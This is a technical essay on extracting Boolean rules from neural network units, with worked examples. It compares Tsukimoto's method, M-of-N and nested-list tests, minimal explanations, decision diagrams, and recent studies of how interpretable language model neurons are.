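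0.0899x₁ − 1.2073x₂ − 0.1226x₃ + 1.1226x₄ + 0.825

Here x₁ and x₂ stand for large amounts of two materials, and x₃ and x₄ for two manufacturing processes, P and Q. Morita and Tsukimoto round all 16 values and simplify the result to "not x₂, or x₂ and x₄". Testing terms directly gives a shorter rule. The lowest value with x₄ on is 0.825 + 1.1226 − 1.2073 − 0.1226 = 0.618, so x₄ is enough by itself and the rule becomes "not x₂, or x₄". The two rules are logically equivalent, but the first makes process Q look relevant only when the product uses a lot of the second material.

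Tsukimoto says that the algorithm works for any network whose units have a monotone output function, however the network was trained. This follows because the test requires only that the lowest sum produce the lowest activation. The tests in KT and Subset also depend only on the sum, so this is not a special advantage over them.

### Where the polynomial comes from

The algorithm is a breadth-first search over terms of at most k literals, where k is set in advance. It skips any term that contains an already accepted term, and joins the accepted terms with "or".

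If each input can appear in only its one useful form, the number of terms with at most k literals is

C(n, 1) + C(n, 2) + … + C(n, k)

where C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j inputs from n. When n is much larger than k, the last item dominates and is close to nᵏ/k!. A program that tries both forms of every input has at most 2ᵏ times as many terms to test, which is a constant factor once k is fixed. Each test is also cheap. If the program adds up all the unit's negative weights once at the start, it needs to adjust that total for only the k or fewer inputs in the term. The total work therefore grows in proportion to nᵏ.

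| Longest term allowed | Terms for 20 inputs | Terms for 100 inputs | Terms for 4,096 inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 100 | 4,096 |
| 2 | 210 | 5,050 | 8.4 million |
| 3 | 1,350 | 166,750 | 11.5 billion |
| 5 | 21,699 | 79 million | 9.6 × 10¹⁵ |
| no limit | 1,048,575 | 1.3 × 10³⁰ | 10¹²³³ |

The last column is the number of pixels in one of the brain scans that Kakimoto and colleagues analysed. They looked for rules that link active areas of the brain to tasks such as finger tapping, and say that the procedure usually stops at terms of two or three literals. With thousands of inputs, even going from two literals to three multiplies the work by more than a thousand.

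The algorithm is therefore polynomial for any fixed k. If k can be as large as n, the sum above is 2ⁿ − 1 and the algorithm is exponential. Liu and colleagues likewise say that Tsukimoto's method is polynomial if a constant bounds the size of each term and is otherwise "an exponential time algorithm, or an approximate one". *NN2Rules* (2022) states the same condition for an algorithm that builds a truth table for every neuron.

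The search is polynomial because each rule is limited to k conditions, not because of the rounding or the one-sum test. KT already tested each candidate with one sum, and its own limit of k conditions also leaves about nᵏ candidates. Tsukimoto's papers add a definition of what the rules should approximate and an extension to continuous inputs, but not a faster way to find all of a unit's rules.

### Whether long terms matter

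Tsukimoto's stated reason for stopping early is readability. According to the patent, longer terms make the propositions complex and hard to understand, so it is better to choose in advance a length that people can grasp fairly easily. This is a good reason to avoid long terms, but not a reason to think the unit behaves much the same without them.

Liu and colleagues object that the user has to choose the maximum length. If it is too small, the algorithm may fail to extract a function, and if it is too large, the running time may be too long. One of their test units illustrates the first problem. It has weights of 0.5, 0.4, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, and is on when the sum is at least 1. Tsukimoto's algorithm finds four rules, each of which combines x₁ and x₂ with one of the other inputs. With a limit of two it would find none, because the weights of x₁ and x₂ add up to only 0.9 and the unit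 needs at least one of the small weights to reach 1.

With a length limit, the result is also no longer guaranteed to be the nearest Boolean function. If a unit needs any ten of its 20 equally weighted inputs, a search with a limit of nine describes it as always off, which is wrong for 59% of input patterns. The function "always on" is simpler than any conjunctive rule and is wrong for only 41%. The algorithm treats input patterns covered only by excluded terms as "off" and doesn't look for the best approximation that the remaining terms could give.

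A length limit also doesn't guarantee a readable result. A unit that needs any three of 20 equally weighted inputs has 1,140 rules, which are too many to understand at a glance even though each one is short.

Fourier analysis, which Tsukimoto and Morita (2002) use in *Nonmonotonic Reasoning by Neural Networks* to rank inputs by their influence, does not provide a better defence of short terms. The transform writes a function as a weighted sum of simpler functions, each of which records whether an even or odd number of inputs in some set are on. If "on" and "off" are coded as +1 and −1, the squares of the weights add up to 1. For the 20-input unit, the sets containing a single input account for 0.62 of this total. Much of the unit's behaviour is therefore simple in the Fourier sense, but its shortest conjunctive rule has ten conditions.

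The same paper gives a reason to be cautious about descriptions that use few inputs. Tsukimoto and Morita trained small networks to recognise birds, things that fly and penguins. The statement "birds fly" held when they compared the networks using only the most influential input, but failed when they used more inputs. "Penguins do not fly" still held with all the inputs. They treat a conclusion as less reliable if it holds only when most inputs are ignored, and prefer the more reliable conclusion when two conflict. These conclusions concern relations between whole networks, but limiting the length of terms from a single unit carries a similar risk, because exceptions often take more conditions to describe than the general case.

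### Fitting the rules to the training data

The version in the patent differs from the plain test in two ways. It finds the lowest activation among only the training examples that satisfy the term, and rejects a term that no training example satisfies. It also separates important inputs, which still contribute their lowest value to the total, from unimportant ones, which contribute their average.

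The program sorts the inputs by the size of their weights to decide which are important. It extracts a function using only the input with the largest weight, measures the error, and then repeats the process with the next input added. It stops when the error is small enough or begins to rise. Tsukimoto argues that small weights act like noise, making the rules more complicated and less accurate.

On the example unit, suppose that x₅ and x₆ are unimportant and that each is on in half of the relevant training examples. Together they then subtract 1 from the total, not 2. The pair x₁ and x₃ passes with 7, and the complete list has three rules:

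- x₁ and x₂
- x₁ and x₃
- x₂ and x₃ and x₄

These rules are wrong for three of the 64 possible inputs. They miss two that switch the unit on, and "x₁ and x₃" wrongly applies to one that leaves it off. The safer method of subtracting the full 2 gives only true rules but misses five inputs that switch the unit on. Averaging is more accurate here, but a rule it produces may not guarantee that the unit is on.

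Tsukimoto argues for using only the training examples because a network is less reliable elsewhere. In the voting data described below, 16 yes-or-no votes allow 65,536 combinations, and the examples cover less than 1% of them. The network's answers for the rest are unchecked guesses, and Tsukimoto argues that including them makes the extracted function less accurate. Leaving them out is reasonable if the rules are meant to describe the data. But a user who wants to know what the network will do with an unfamiliar case needs rules that account for the unchecked combinations, which this version of the test ignores.

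### Votes and mushrooms

In the first experiment, Tsukimoto trained networks to identify the party of members of the US Congress from their votes on 16 issues in 1984, using the 232 examples with no missing values. The networks had zero, three or four hidden units, and each size was trained from three sets of starting weights. Terms in the rules could have at most two literals. The networks classified all 232 members correctly, and Tsukimoto tested the rules on the same members.

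| Hidden units | Accuracy of the rules from three starting points |
|---|---|
| 0 | 97.4%, 97.4%, 97.4% |
| 3 | 98.3%, 98.7%, 97.4% |
| 4 | 97.4%, 97.4%, 97.4% |

These percentages correspond to three to six mistakes. Testing on the training data usually exaggerates accuracy, but Tsukimoto wanted to compare the rules with the network. Because the network was always right on these data, the figures also measure fidelity, the share of examples on which the rules and the network agree. They don't indicate how well the rules would do on members outside the training data.

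One network with three hidden units produced a rule that classifies a member as a Democrat if the member voted against freezing physicians' fees, or if the member voted for the budget resolution, against a ban on anti-satellite tests and for cutting back the Synthetic Fuels Corporation. The rule for Republicans is the negation of this one. The second half of the Democratic rule has three conditions, although the limit was two, because the limit applies to the terms for each unit and combining the rules of hidden and output units can produce longer terms.

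The second experiment used the same procedure on 4,062 mushrooms, with 22 attributes each. Rules from the networks with no hidden units or three hidden units were 98.5% accurate from every starting point. With four hidden units, the accuracies were 98.5%, 97.0% and 97.4%. One network gave the rule that a mushroom is edible if it has broad gills and either smells of almond or anise or has no smell. The rule is short and easy to apply, but an accuracy of 98.5% means about 60 mistakes, and the patent does not state how many of these were poisonous mushrooms classed as edible.

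Both tasks are easy tests of a method for explaining hidden units. A network with no hidden layer has only one unit per class, and its rules did about as well as those from the larger networks. Adding a hidden layer corrected the classification of at most three members of Congress and never improved the rules for the mushrooms. The experiments show that two-literal terms can be enough on real data, at least when a few attributes nearly determine the class.

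### Continuous inputs

Tsukimoto extends the method to measurements by rescaling each one so that its smallest value becomes 0 and its largest becomes 1. The logical operations then become arithmetic:

- "x" is the number x, and "not x" is 1 − x.
- "f and g" is the product fg.
- "f or g" is f + g − fg.

After each operation, any power of a variable, such as x², becomes x. This step makes the operations obey the laws of Boolean algebra. Otherwise, "x and x" would be x² instead of x, and "x and not x" would be x − x² instead of 0. Tsukimoto calls the resulting functions continuous Boolean functions. They are deliberately qualitative, so a unit whose output rises slowly with x and one whose output rises steeply both count as "proportional to x".

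The program selects terms with the same test as before, but the rules mean something different when the inputs are measurements. In the example unit, the guarantee for "x₁ and x₂" fails once x₁ drops to 0.9, so the rule means only that the unit tends to become more active as x₁ and x₂ increase, without giving a value at which the unit switches on.

The experiment for this version used a well-known set of measurements of 150 irises from three species. The inputs were the length and width of the sepals and petals, and training stopped after 20,000 iterations. With two hidden units, the rules were 94.7% accurate from all three starting points. With three, they were 94.7%, 95.3% and 94.7% accurate, so they misclassified seven or eight flowers. One network with three hidden units gave these rules:

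- Setosa: the petal is short and narrow.
- Versicolor: the petal is long and narrow, or short and wide.
- Virginica: the petal is long and wide.

To classify a flower, Tsukimoto calculates the value of each species' rule and picks the species with the highest value. Suppose a flower's rescaled petal length is 0.6 and its rescaled petal width is 0.5. The setosa rule gives 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2, and the virginica rule gives 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3. The two halves of the versicolor rule give 0.3 and 0.2. Their product is 0 because it contains "length and not length", so the rule's value is their sum, 0.5, and the flower is classified as versicolor.

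This flower's petals are medium in both length and width, although the versicolor rule describes petals as "long and narrow, or short and wide." When the rescaled length and width are equal, the versicolor rule wins if they lie between one third and two thirds. The rule can therefore pick out medium-sized petals, which a reader would be unlikely to guess from its wording.

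## Exact answers in polynomial time for easier questions

Tsukimoto's limit on term length saves time by leaving out rules. An exact method can also run in polynomial time if it solves an easier problem than listing every rule of an arbitrary unit. It can be limited to units with a simple structure, compute how often a unit is on, explain the output for a single input, or describe the unit in a format other than DNF.

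### Units that have a short description

Liu and colleagues check whether a unit fits one of two short formats. One is a nested list, which goes through the inputs in order and stops at the first one that determines the output. The other is an M-of-N rule that covers all the unit's inputs. Both tests start from the all-positive form, with the weights sorted from largest to smallest.

The nested-list test looks at the input with the largest weight:

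1. If this weight reaches the threshold by itself, write "x₁ or …" and continue with the remaining inputs and the same threshold.
2. If all the other weights together fall short of the threshold, write "x₁ and …" and continue with the remaining inputs, after subtracting x₁'s weight from the threshold.
3. If neither is true, stop. The unit has no nested list.

Their example unit has weights of 0.5, 0.4, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1 and a threshold of 1. The first weight is too small to reach the threshold by itself, and the other five add up to only 0.8, so the unit cannot be on without x₁. With x₁ on, the remaining threshold is 0.5. The next weight, 0.4, is too small by itself, and the last four add up to only 0.4, so x₂ is necessary too. The remaining threshold is then 0.1, which any of the last four inputs can reach. The resulting rule is "x₁ and x₂ and (x₃ or x₄ or x₅ or x₆)", which mentions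 each input once and replaces Tsukimoto's four rules.

The test can always start with the heaviest input. If any input is sufficient by itself, the heaviest one is too, and if any input is necessary, so is the heaviest. The test can therefore be completed in one pass through the inputs.

For each possible M, the M-of-N test checks that the M lightest inputs together reach the threshold and that the M − 1 heaviest fall short of it. With weights of 0.5, 0.5, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.4 and a threshold of 0.8, the two lightest inputs reach exactly 0.8 and the heaviest reaches only 0.5. The unit is therefore on when at least two of its five inputs are on. Tsukimoto's algorithm lists all ten pairs of inputs for the same unit. The equal-weight unit with 20 inputs passes the M-of-N test at M = 10.

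Few of the functions that a unit could compute have a nested list. Liu and colleagues show that there are at most n! × 5ⁿ nested lists for n inputs, while units with n inputs can compute at least 2^(n(n−1)/2) different functions. With 20 inputs, fewer than one in 10²⁴ of these functions has a nested list. However, trained units are not a random sample of these functions, and Liu and colleagues cite reports that many functions in biology have the nested form.

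### Splitting a unit that fails both tests

In its all-positive form, the example unit has weights of 5, 4, 3, 2, 1 and 1 and needs a total of at least 9. It fails the nested-list test at the first step, because the largest weight, 5, is less than 9 and the other weights add up to 11, which is enough without it. It also fails the M-of-N test, because the two heaviest inputs are enough to reach 9, but it takes five of the lightest.

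For such units, the algorithm splits the problem on the heaviest input. The example unit is on if x₁ is on and the other inputs contribute at least 4, or if x₁ is off and they contribute at least 9. The algorithm then applies both tests to each half and further splits any half where both fail.

The half without x₁ has a nested list, "x₂ and x₃ and (x₄ or (not x₅ and not x₆))". The half with x₁ fails both tests and needs two more splits. The full result says that the unit is on in either of these cases:

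- x₁ is on, together with at least one of: x₂; x₃ and (x₄ or not x₅ or not x₆); x₄ and not x₅ and not x₆.
- x₂ and x₃ are on, together with x₄ or (not x₅ and not x₆).

This formula has 14 conditions, compared with 22 in the seven minimal rules. Multiplying out the brackets gives exactly those seven rules. The reduction is modest, and in the worst case the splitting still takes exponential time and produces an exponentially long formula.

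The algorithm can also miss a short description. Liu and colleagues give a unit with weights of 12, 11, 11, 10, 10, 10 and 1 and a threshold of 29. Any three of the first six inputs reach the threshold, no two do, and the last input never matters, so the unit is a 3-of-6 rule. But the M-of-N test covers all seven inputs, and the unit fails it because the three smallest weights add up to only 21. Splitting then produces a nested formula with 34 conditions.

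They suggest also trying a split on the lightest input and keeping whichever formula is shorter, though this takes considerably more time. Here, both halves of that split would be the same 3-of-6 rule. In some places, the formulas printed for this version mistakenly drop an input that the unit may still need. Followed literally, they would miss the case where only the first three inputs are on.

### What the formulas looked like for trained networks

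In their experiments, Liu and colleagues extracted a formula for each unit and combined the formulas layer by layer. To keep the results short, they limited terms to three literals and removed the M-of-N test, so they tested an approximate version of the algorithm. For example, with weights of 5, 3, 3, 2 and 2 and a threshold of 10, the limited version misses the case where every input except x₁ is on.

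They trained three network architectures on each of three datasets. The first dataset came from a known rule about the mammalian cell cycle that has the nested form and uses five inputs. They added ten irrelevant inputs and generated 16,384 examples, and all three networks yielded the correct rule. This was a favourable test because the five relevant yes-or-no inputs have only 32 combinations, and each appeared about 500 times.

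On the 1984 congressional votes, all three networks gave the same rule for Democrats that Tsukimoto had found, with 98.3% accuracy. The vote on physicians' fees is 96.9% accurate by itself, so the rule's other three conditions correct only a few cases.

The rule for the 5,644 mushrooms was that a mushroom is edible if its spore print is not green and it smells of almond, anise or nothing. It was 99.7% accurate, with about 17 mistakes. C4.5, a standard program for learning decision trees, found the same rule without the spore condition, which was 98.7% accurate. Liu and colleagues also tested Tsukimoto's rule about broad gills and smell on the 4,062 mushrooms that Tsukimoto had used, and measured 95.6% accuracy, although Tsukimoto's patent gives between 97.0% and 98.5% for its mushroom rules.

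The length of the mushroom rule depended on when training stopped. In a further test on one architecture, the rule stayed the same until the training error became very small, then grew to more than 20 literals despite the limit on term length. Liu and colleagues see this as a sign of overfitting and recommend choosing the stopping point carefully. Two networks with nearly the same accuracy can therefore have very different rules.

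### How often a unit is on

A reader may be content to know that a unit is usually on when x₁ is on. Liu and colleagues compute such probabilities exactly, assuming that the inputs are independent and that input i is on with a known probability pᵢ. Let T(i, s) be the probability that the inputs from number i onwards contribute at least s. Input i is either on, which leaves s − wᵢ for the later inputs to contribute, or off, which leaves s:

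T(i, s) = pᵢ T(i+1, s − wᵢ) + (1 − pᵢ) T(i+1, s)

The probability is 1 once s is zero or less, and 0 if s is positive and no inputs remain. The program stores each value it computes so that it never computes the same one twice, a technique called dynamic programming.

If every input of the example unit is on half the time, the first step is

T(1, 9) = ½ T(2, 4) + ½ T(2, 9) = ½ × 24/32 + ½ × 5/32 = 29/64

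which agrees with the 29 active inputs out of 64. The two halves are also useful separately. The unit is on 75% of the time when x₁ is on and 16% of the time when x₁ is off. Fixing x₁ and x₃ gives 94%, so the pair that narrowly failed the worst-case test makes a good probabilistic rule.

With whole-number weights, the table has at most n × θ entries. For the equal-weight unit with 20 inputs, weights of 10 and a threshold of 95, this is 1,900 entries, far fewer than the rows of the full table. But the number of entries grows with the threshold, and each extra decimal place in the weights makes the threshold ten times larger once the weights are converted to whole numbers. Computer scientists call such an algorithm pseudo-polynomial because its running time is polynomial in the size of the numbers but can be exponential in the number of digits needed to write them. Liu and colleagues kept the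 numbers small by rescaling and rounding the trained weights. The probabilities are then exact for the rounded unit, which may differ slightly from the original.

The tests used small networks with ten inputs and two hidden units. The table needs an extra dimension for each hidden unit, and the general problem for networks with a hidden layer is NP-hard, which means that a fast algorithm for it would also yield fast algorithms for many other problems that have no known ones. One network had learned to switch on when at least five of its ten inputs were on. The true probability that this network is on, given that its first input is on, is 0.74609, and the program returned 0.7461. Estimates from 100 random samples were typically off by about 0.045.

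A larger sample would have narrowed that gap with little extra computation, but sampling has more trouble with rare events. For a network that is on only when all 20 inputs are on, the program computed the correct probability of about one in a million, while 100 runs of 100 samples each found no active cases.

Liu and colleagues also ranked inputs by these probabilities and used the ranking to build short rules. From 202 cases of moral judgement, they built the rule that a person is guilty if the victim did not benefit, no external force was involved and the harm was severe. This rule was 96% accurate, and a similar one for 3,196 chess endgames was 90.4% accurate. The program produced only the ranking, and an input with a high probability did not always belong in the best rule. In the moral cases, intent ranked above external force but was not in the rule.

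### One rule for one input

Explaining why a unit was on for a particular patient requires only one rule that applies to that patient, not the full list. Gallant's *Matrix controlled expert system producible from examples*, a patent filed in 1985 and granted in 1988, contains the test needed to find such a rule. It codes each input as +1 if true, −1 if false and 0 if unknown. The output is certain once the absolute value of the weighted sum of the known inputs exceeds the sum of the absolute values of the weights on the unknown ones. If the output is still uncertain, the program looks for more information about the unknown input with the largest weight.

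Gallant's MACIE selected the conditions for its explanations in the same largest-first order. In a later paper, Gallant called it "amusing" that the system produces if-then rules to justify its conclusions even though its knowledge base contains none.

In Gallant's coding, the example unit keeps its weights of 5, 4, 3, 2, −1 and −1, has an added constant of −1, and is on when the total is above zero. Suppose x₁, x₃, x₄ and x₅ are on and x₂ and x₆ are off. The facts that help switch the unit on are x₁, x₃, x₄ and "not x₆", in decreasing order of weight size.

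| Condition added | Sum over known inputs | Total weight of unknown inputs |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 4 | 11 |
| x₃ | 7 | 8 |
| x₄ | 9 | 6 |

The known sum now outweighs everything still unknown, so the explanation is "x₁ and x₃ and x₄".

In *An Efficient Hybrid Rule Based Inference Engine with Explanation Capability*, Hatzilygeroudis and Prentzas similarly drop the helpful conditions with the smallest weights. Their example uses invented diseases and drugs. The unit for one drug, biramibio, has a constant of −4.0 and a weight of −3.6 on hair loss. For a patient with hair loss the sum is −7.6, and the two diseases that the unit also considers can change it by at most 6.4, so it stays negative. Hair loss alone therefore explains why the treatment is not biramibio. Another printed explanation leaves out a negation, so it gives the drug placibin to a patient who is allergic to it. The patient in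 the example is not allergic.

Marques-Silva and colleagues proved in 2020 that the largest-first method always finds a rule with as few conditions as possible. If a shortest rule for the given input lacks the heaviest helpful condition, swapping one of its conditions for that one keeps the rule the same length and cannot lower its total weight, so the rule is still sufficient. Repeating the swap for the next heaviest condition, and so on, produces the rule that the largest-first method finds. The method only sorts the weights and adds them up, which takes time proportional to n log n for n weights.

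The order in which literals are added or removed can affect the rule's length. If all six useful literals are true, adding the heaviest first gives "x₁ and x₂". Starting from all six and trying to remove the heaviest first gives "x₂ and x₃ and not x₅ and not x₆", which is also minimal but twice as long.

The proof works only if every condition counts equally. Gallant's patent suggests giving each input a cost, because some facts are harder to obtain than others. If x₁ requires a medical test that costs 10 and each other condition costs 1, "x₁ and x₂" costs 11, while "x₂ and x₃ and x₄" costs 3. Finding the cheapest sufficient set is a version of the knapsack problem and is NP-hard, although pseudo-polynomial algorithms exist.

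The method also works for measurements with known limits. For an input with a positive weight, the condition is then that the input is at least its present value. If x₁ is only 0.9 in the example unit, "x₁ and x₂" is no longer sufficient, so the rule needs a third condition.

In tests on naive Bayes classifiers, the largest-first method found a rule in at most a few tens of microseconds. Anchor, the sampling tool whose rules often had counterexamples, took 1.55 seconds on average, and SHAP, which scores the importance of each input, took about 100 seconds. The largest-first method is so fast because it uses the weights of a linear model, while Anchor and SHAP work on many kinds of model.

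For yes-or-no inputs, the shortest rule is also the most general, because each condition halves the number of inputs the rule covers. When conditions are ranges of numbers, the shortest rule may not be the most general, because one range can be much wider than another. *Most General Explanations of Tree Ensembles (Extended Version)* (2025) addresses this harder problem for models made of many decision trees by looking for the rule that covers as much of the input space as possible while still guaranteeing the prediction.

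### Every rule, one after another

The same ordering lets Marques-Silva and colleagues' search find all the other rules after the first. The time between rules grows linearly with the number of inputs, so the search has polynomial delay. Earlier work on knapsack constraints had achieved a delay that grows with the square of the number of items.

A user can therefore stop at any time without having spent time on rules that were never output. But the first rules may be a poor summary of the unit. In the equal-weight unit with 20 inputs, the first 11 rules all contain x₁ to x₉ and differ only in the tenth condition. Together they cover about 0.3% of the input combinations that switch the unit on.

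Even a single decision can have a very long list of rules. Marques-Silva and colleagues found an average of about 29,000 minimal rules per instance, although they stopped counting at one million. They compared the conditions that occur most often in these lists with the conditions chosen by Anchor and SHAP. The overlap was usually considerable, but for more than 2,000 instances Anchor's explanation contained none of the most common conditions. In the example above, both minimal rules that apply contain x₁ and x₃, but only one contains x₄.

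### Decision diagrams

A decision diagram is a flowchart that checks one input at a time and ends at "on" or "off". In an ordered binary decision diagram, every route checks the inputs in the same order, and different routes can lead to the same box. Shi, Shih and colleagues (2020) convert units to this format in *On Tractable Representations of Binary Neural Networks*. One of their units has weights of 1.15 on A, 0.95 on B and −1.05 on C, and is on when the sum is at least 0.52. If C is off, either A or B is enough to turn the unit on, but if C is on, both are needed.

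The diagram for the example unit has 11 boxes. The third column shows how much the unchecked inputs, including the current one, must still contribute.

| Box | Condition checked | Still needed | If true | If false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | x₁ | 9 | box 2 | box 3 |
| 2 | x₂ | 4 | on | box 4 |
| 3 | x₂ | 9 | box 5 | off |
| 4 | x₃ | 4 | box 6 | box 7 |
| 5 | x₃ | 5 | box 8 | off |
| 6 | x₄ | 1 | on | box 9 |
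| 7 | x₄ | 4 | box 10 | off |
| 8 | x₄ | 2 | on | box 10 |
| 9 | not x₅ | 1 | on | box 11 |
| 10 | not x₅ | 2 | box 11 | off |
| 11 | not x₆ | 1 | on | off |

Two routes can share a box if they have checked the same inputs and still need the same amount. For example, the routes through boxes 7 and 8 both lead to box 10. The amount still needed is s in Liu and colleagues' table, so their dynamic program in effect adds up probabilities along this diagram.

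Sharing saves far more in larger units. The equal-weight unit with 20 inputs needs only 110 boxes, because the diagram only has to track how many inputs have been on so far. But it still has 184,756 routes to "on", one for each minimal rule, just as the example unit's diagram has seven. A computer can use the diagram directly, but a person who wants if-then rules has to write out all 184,756 routes.

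For arbitrary weights, the diagram's size grows at worst in proportion to 2^(n/2), which is about a thousand for 20 inputs, a million for 40, and 2 × 10³⁴ for the 228 inputs of the promoter network. Constructing the diagram is NP-hard in general. For whole-number weights, Shi and colleagues give a pseudo-polynomial bound proportional to n × W, where W is the sum of the sizes of the weights and the threshold. They convert real weights to whole numbers by multiplying them by a constant and dropping the remaining decimals. This let them handle units with hundreds of inputs, whereas an earlier algorithm was limited to dozens. *Boosting-based Construction of BDDs for Linear Threshold Functions* (2023) continues this work with another way to build the diagrams and applies it to verifying neural networks.

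With a finished diagram, one can quickly answer many questions, such as how many inputs would have to change before the output does. But building a diagram just to list rules may not be worthwhile. Marques-Silva and colleagues tested an older program, STEP, which converts a naive Bayes classifier to a related kind of diagram and then reads off the rules for each instance. It finished the conversion for only nine of 37 classifiers within two hours and 32 gigabytes of memory. For those nine, STEP took 4 to 20 times as long as the direct search to list the rules, even without counting the conversion.

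## Combining unit rules into rules for a whole network

In a network with hidden layers, the rules for an output unit refer to hidden units, not to the inputs the user knows. A program can replace each hidden unit with the rules that switch it on or off, but this can multiply the number of rules. It can instead keep the hidden unit and give it a name, which helps only if the unit has a meaning that a name can capture.

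### Substituting one layer into the next

Fu designed KT for both single-layer and multi-layer networks. As *NN2Rules* describes it, KT starts at the output, finds the rules that confirm or negate it, and works back layer by layer to the inputs. When a rule requires a hidden unit to be on or off, KT replaces that condition with one of the unit's confirming rules if it must be on, or one of its disconfirming rules if it must be off. A hidden unit with several suitable rules produces several versions of the output rule.

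Tsukimoto and Liu and colleagues work forwards from the first layer instead. Working backwards lets the program skip any rules that the next layer does not use.

In a small network, the example unit becomes hidden unit A. Hidden unit B has weights of +10 on x₄, x₅ and x₆ and a bias of 15, so it is on when at least two of those inputs are on. The output unit has a weight of +6 on A, a weight of −6 on B and a bias of 4, so its only rule is "A and not B".

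Unit A has seven confirming rules. Unit B has three disconfirming rules, one for each pair of its inputs that could be off. Substitution therefore gives 7 × 3 = 21 combinations. Six of them contradict themselves, because they require x₄ to be both on and off. Another seven repeat or are subsumed by other combinations. Eight rules remain:

- x₁ and x₂ and not x₄ and not x₅
- x₁ and x₂ and not x₄ and not x₆
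- x₁ and x₂ and not x₅ and not x₆
- x₁ and x₃ and not x₄ and not x₅
- x₁ and x₃ and not x₄ and not x₆
- x₁ and x₃ and not x₅ and not x₆
- x₁ and x₄ and not x₅ and not x₆
- x₂ and x₃ and not x₅ and not x₆

The eight rules cover the 15 inputs, out of 64, for which A is on and B is off. Two of them are unnecessary, although no single rule subsumes either. Whenever "x₁ and x₂ and not x₅ and not x₆" applies, so does another rule: "x₁ and x₄ and not x₅ and not x₆" if x₄ is on, or "x₁ and x₂ and not x₄ and not x₅" if x₄ is off. The rule "x₁ and x₃ and not x₅ and not x₆" is redundant for the same reason. The minimal rules of a single unit are all necessary, but redundancy arises here because x₄ helps to switch on both A and B, which have opposite effects on the output.

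Substitution can also miss a short rule. Suppose the output unit has weights of +6 on both A and B and a bias of 3, so either hidden unit is enough to turn it on. Substitution then gives A's seven rules and B's three confirming rules, but not "x₁ and x₃", although this pair guarantees the output. When x₁ and x₃ are on, A is off only if x₅ and x₆ are on and x₂ and x₄ are off, and then x₅ and x₆ turn B on. The ten rules still give the right answer for every input, but a user looking for the simplest reason will not find it among them.

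### How quickly the rules multiply

If an output rule has k conditions on hidden units, and each condition has r rules that satisfy it, substituting those rules for the conditions produces rᵏ combinations. Five hidden units with seven rules each give 16,807 combinations. Two hidden units with 184,756 rules each, like the equal-weight unit with 20 inputs, give about 34 billion.

Additional layers make the growth much faster. For example, every unit in a network with two hidden layers might have three rules, each with three conditions on the layer below.

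| Unit's layer | Rules in terms of the inputs | Conditions per rule |
|---|---|---|
| First hidden layer | 3 | 3 |
| Second hidden layer | 3 × 3³ = 81 | 9 |
| Output | 3 × 81³ = 1,594,323 | 27 |

These are the numbers before simplification, which can remove most of the rules, as it did in the small network. But a program that simplifies only at the end must first write out all the combinations. Simplifying after each layer helps, though even the simplified list can be exponentially long.

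### Keeping hidden units as named concepts

The small network needs only 11 rules if the rules keep A and B: seven for when A is on, three for when B is off, and "if A and not B, then the output is on". The total is now the sum of the rules for each unit. With five units in each hidden layer, the network in the table has 11 hidden and output units and needs 33 rules instead of 1.6 million.

These rules are useful only if "A" and "B" mean something to the reader. Most units in Towell and Shavlik's KBANN networks have names from the experts' rules, but a few do not, because KBANN adds units to represent alternative ways of reaching the same conclusion.

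In a network that started from random weights, someone has to name the hidden units after training. A good name fits every situation in which the unit is on. "Infection risk" may be a reasonable name for a unit that responds to both fever and recent travel, but any short name for a unit that responds to both fever and the patient's postcode will mislead some readers.

### Do single neurons have one main job?

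Researchers have tested this assumption on large language models, whose hidden units they call neurons. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Cammarata estimated from preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B that roughly 90% of "neuron poles" have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood. A pole is either the positive or the negative side of a neuron's activation. In 2023, an OpenAI project that Cammarata started had found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure.

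Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, calls the essay a working hypothesis and says that the percentages depend on what counts as one job. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Cammarata sees this as one job that has grown. But a rule that named the unit "contains iy" would be misleading, so a neuron with one main job can still be hard to name.

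*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a companion paper, supports a similar view with experiments on another Qwen model. Most neurons had a single role or one that mattered far more than the others, though some had several unrelated roles. Short descriptions predicted with 95% accuracy whether a neuron would fire on a passage when the alternative was random text. The descriptions worked best for strong activations, which also had most of the effect on later layers.

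In Anthropic research on what neurons contribute to the output, Shone and Dunlap (2026, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*) found that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. The same neuron can still respond to unrelated situations at different times. One neuron in a Llama model adds the word "John" when a prompt concerns John the Ripper, a program that cracks passwords, and also when it concerns who wrote the fourth Gospel. Its effect is easy to name, but the situations that activate it have little else in common, and an automated description of those situations did not mention "John". In rule extraction, the conditions in such a unit's own rules would look like an odd mixture, so the best name for the unit would come from its effect on the next layer.

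These findings make naming hidden units more promising than Thrun's or Craven and Shavlik's remarks in the 1990s suggested. They don't show that it works for the small networks people used subset search on. Cammarata's experiments with image models suggest that a smaller network uses broader concepts, such as one neuron for many kinds of car, instead of combining unrelated ones. But even the smallest of those models was probably far larger than a network with three or four hidden units.

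Explanations that mention many units are also more likely to include one that is hard to name. If each unit had an independent 90% chance of having one main job, the chance that all five units in a rule with five hidden conditions did would be only 59%. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that small sets of neurons, not single ones, represent intermediate steps such as going from a city to its state. Larger models also use more neurons at a time. inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, measured how many neurons 23 models had to keep for each token (a word or part of a word) to leave their predictions almost unchanged. From the smallest to the largest Gemma 3 model, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, but the number needed rose about twentyfold.

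### When a hidden unit is only partly on

Two correct unit rules can produce a false rule when joined, because the output unit receives the hidden unit's actual activation, not the 1 assumed in the rule. This happens in the small network if its units have the ordinary logistic curve instead of a steep one. B's activation is practically zero in every row of the table.

| Inputs that are on | A's weighted sum | A's activation | Output unit's weighted sum | Output (bias 4) |
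|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ and x₂ | 9 | 0.92 | 5.5 | on |
| x₁ and x₃ | 8 | 0.82 | 4.9 | on |
| x₂ and x₃ | 7 | 0.62 | 3.7 | off |

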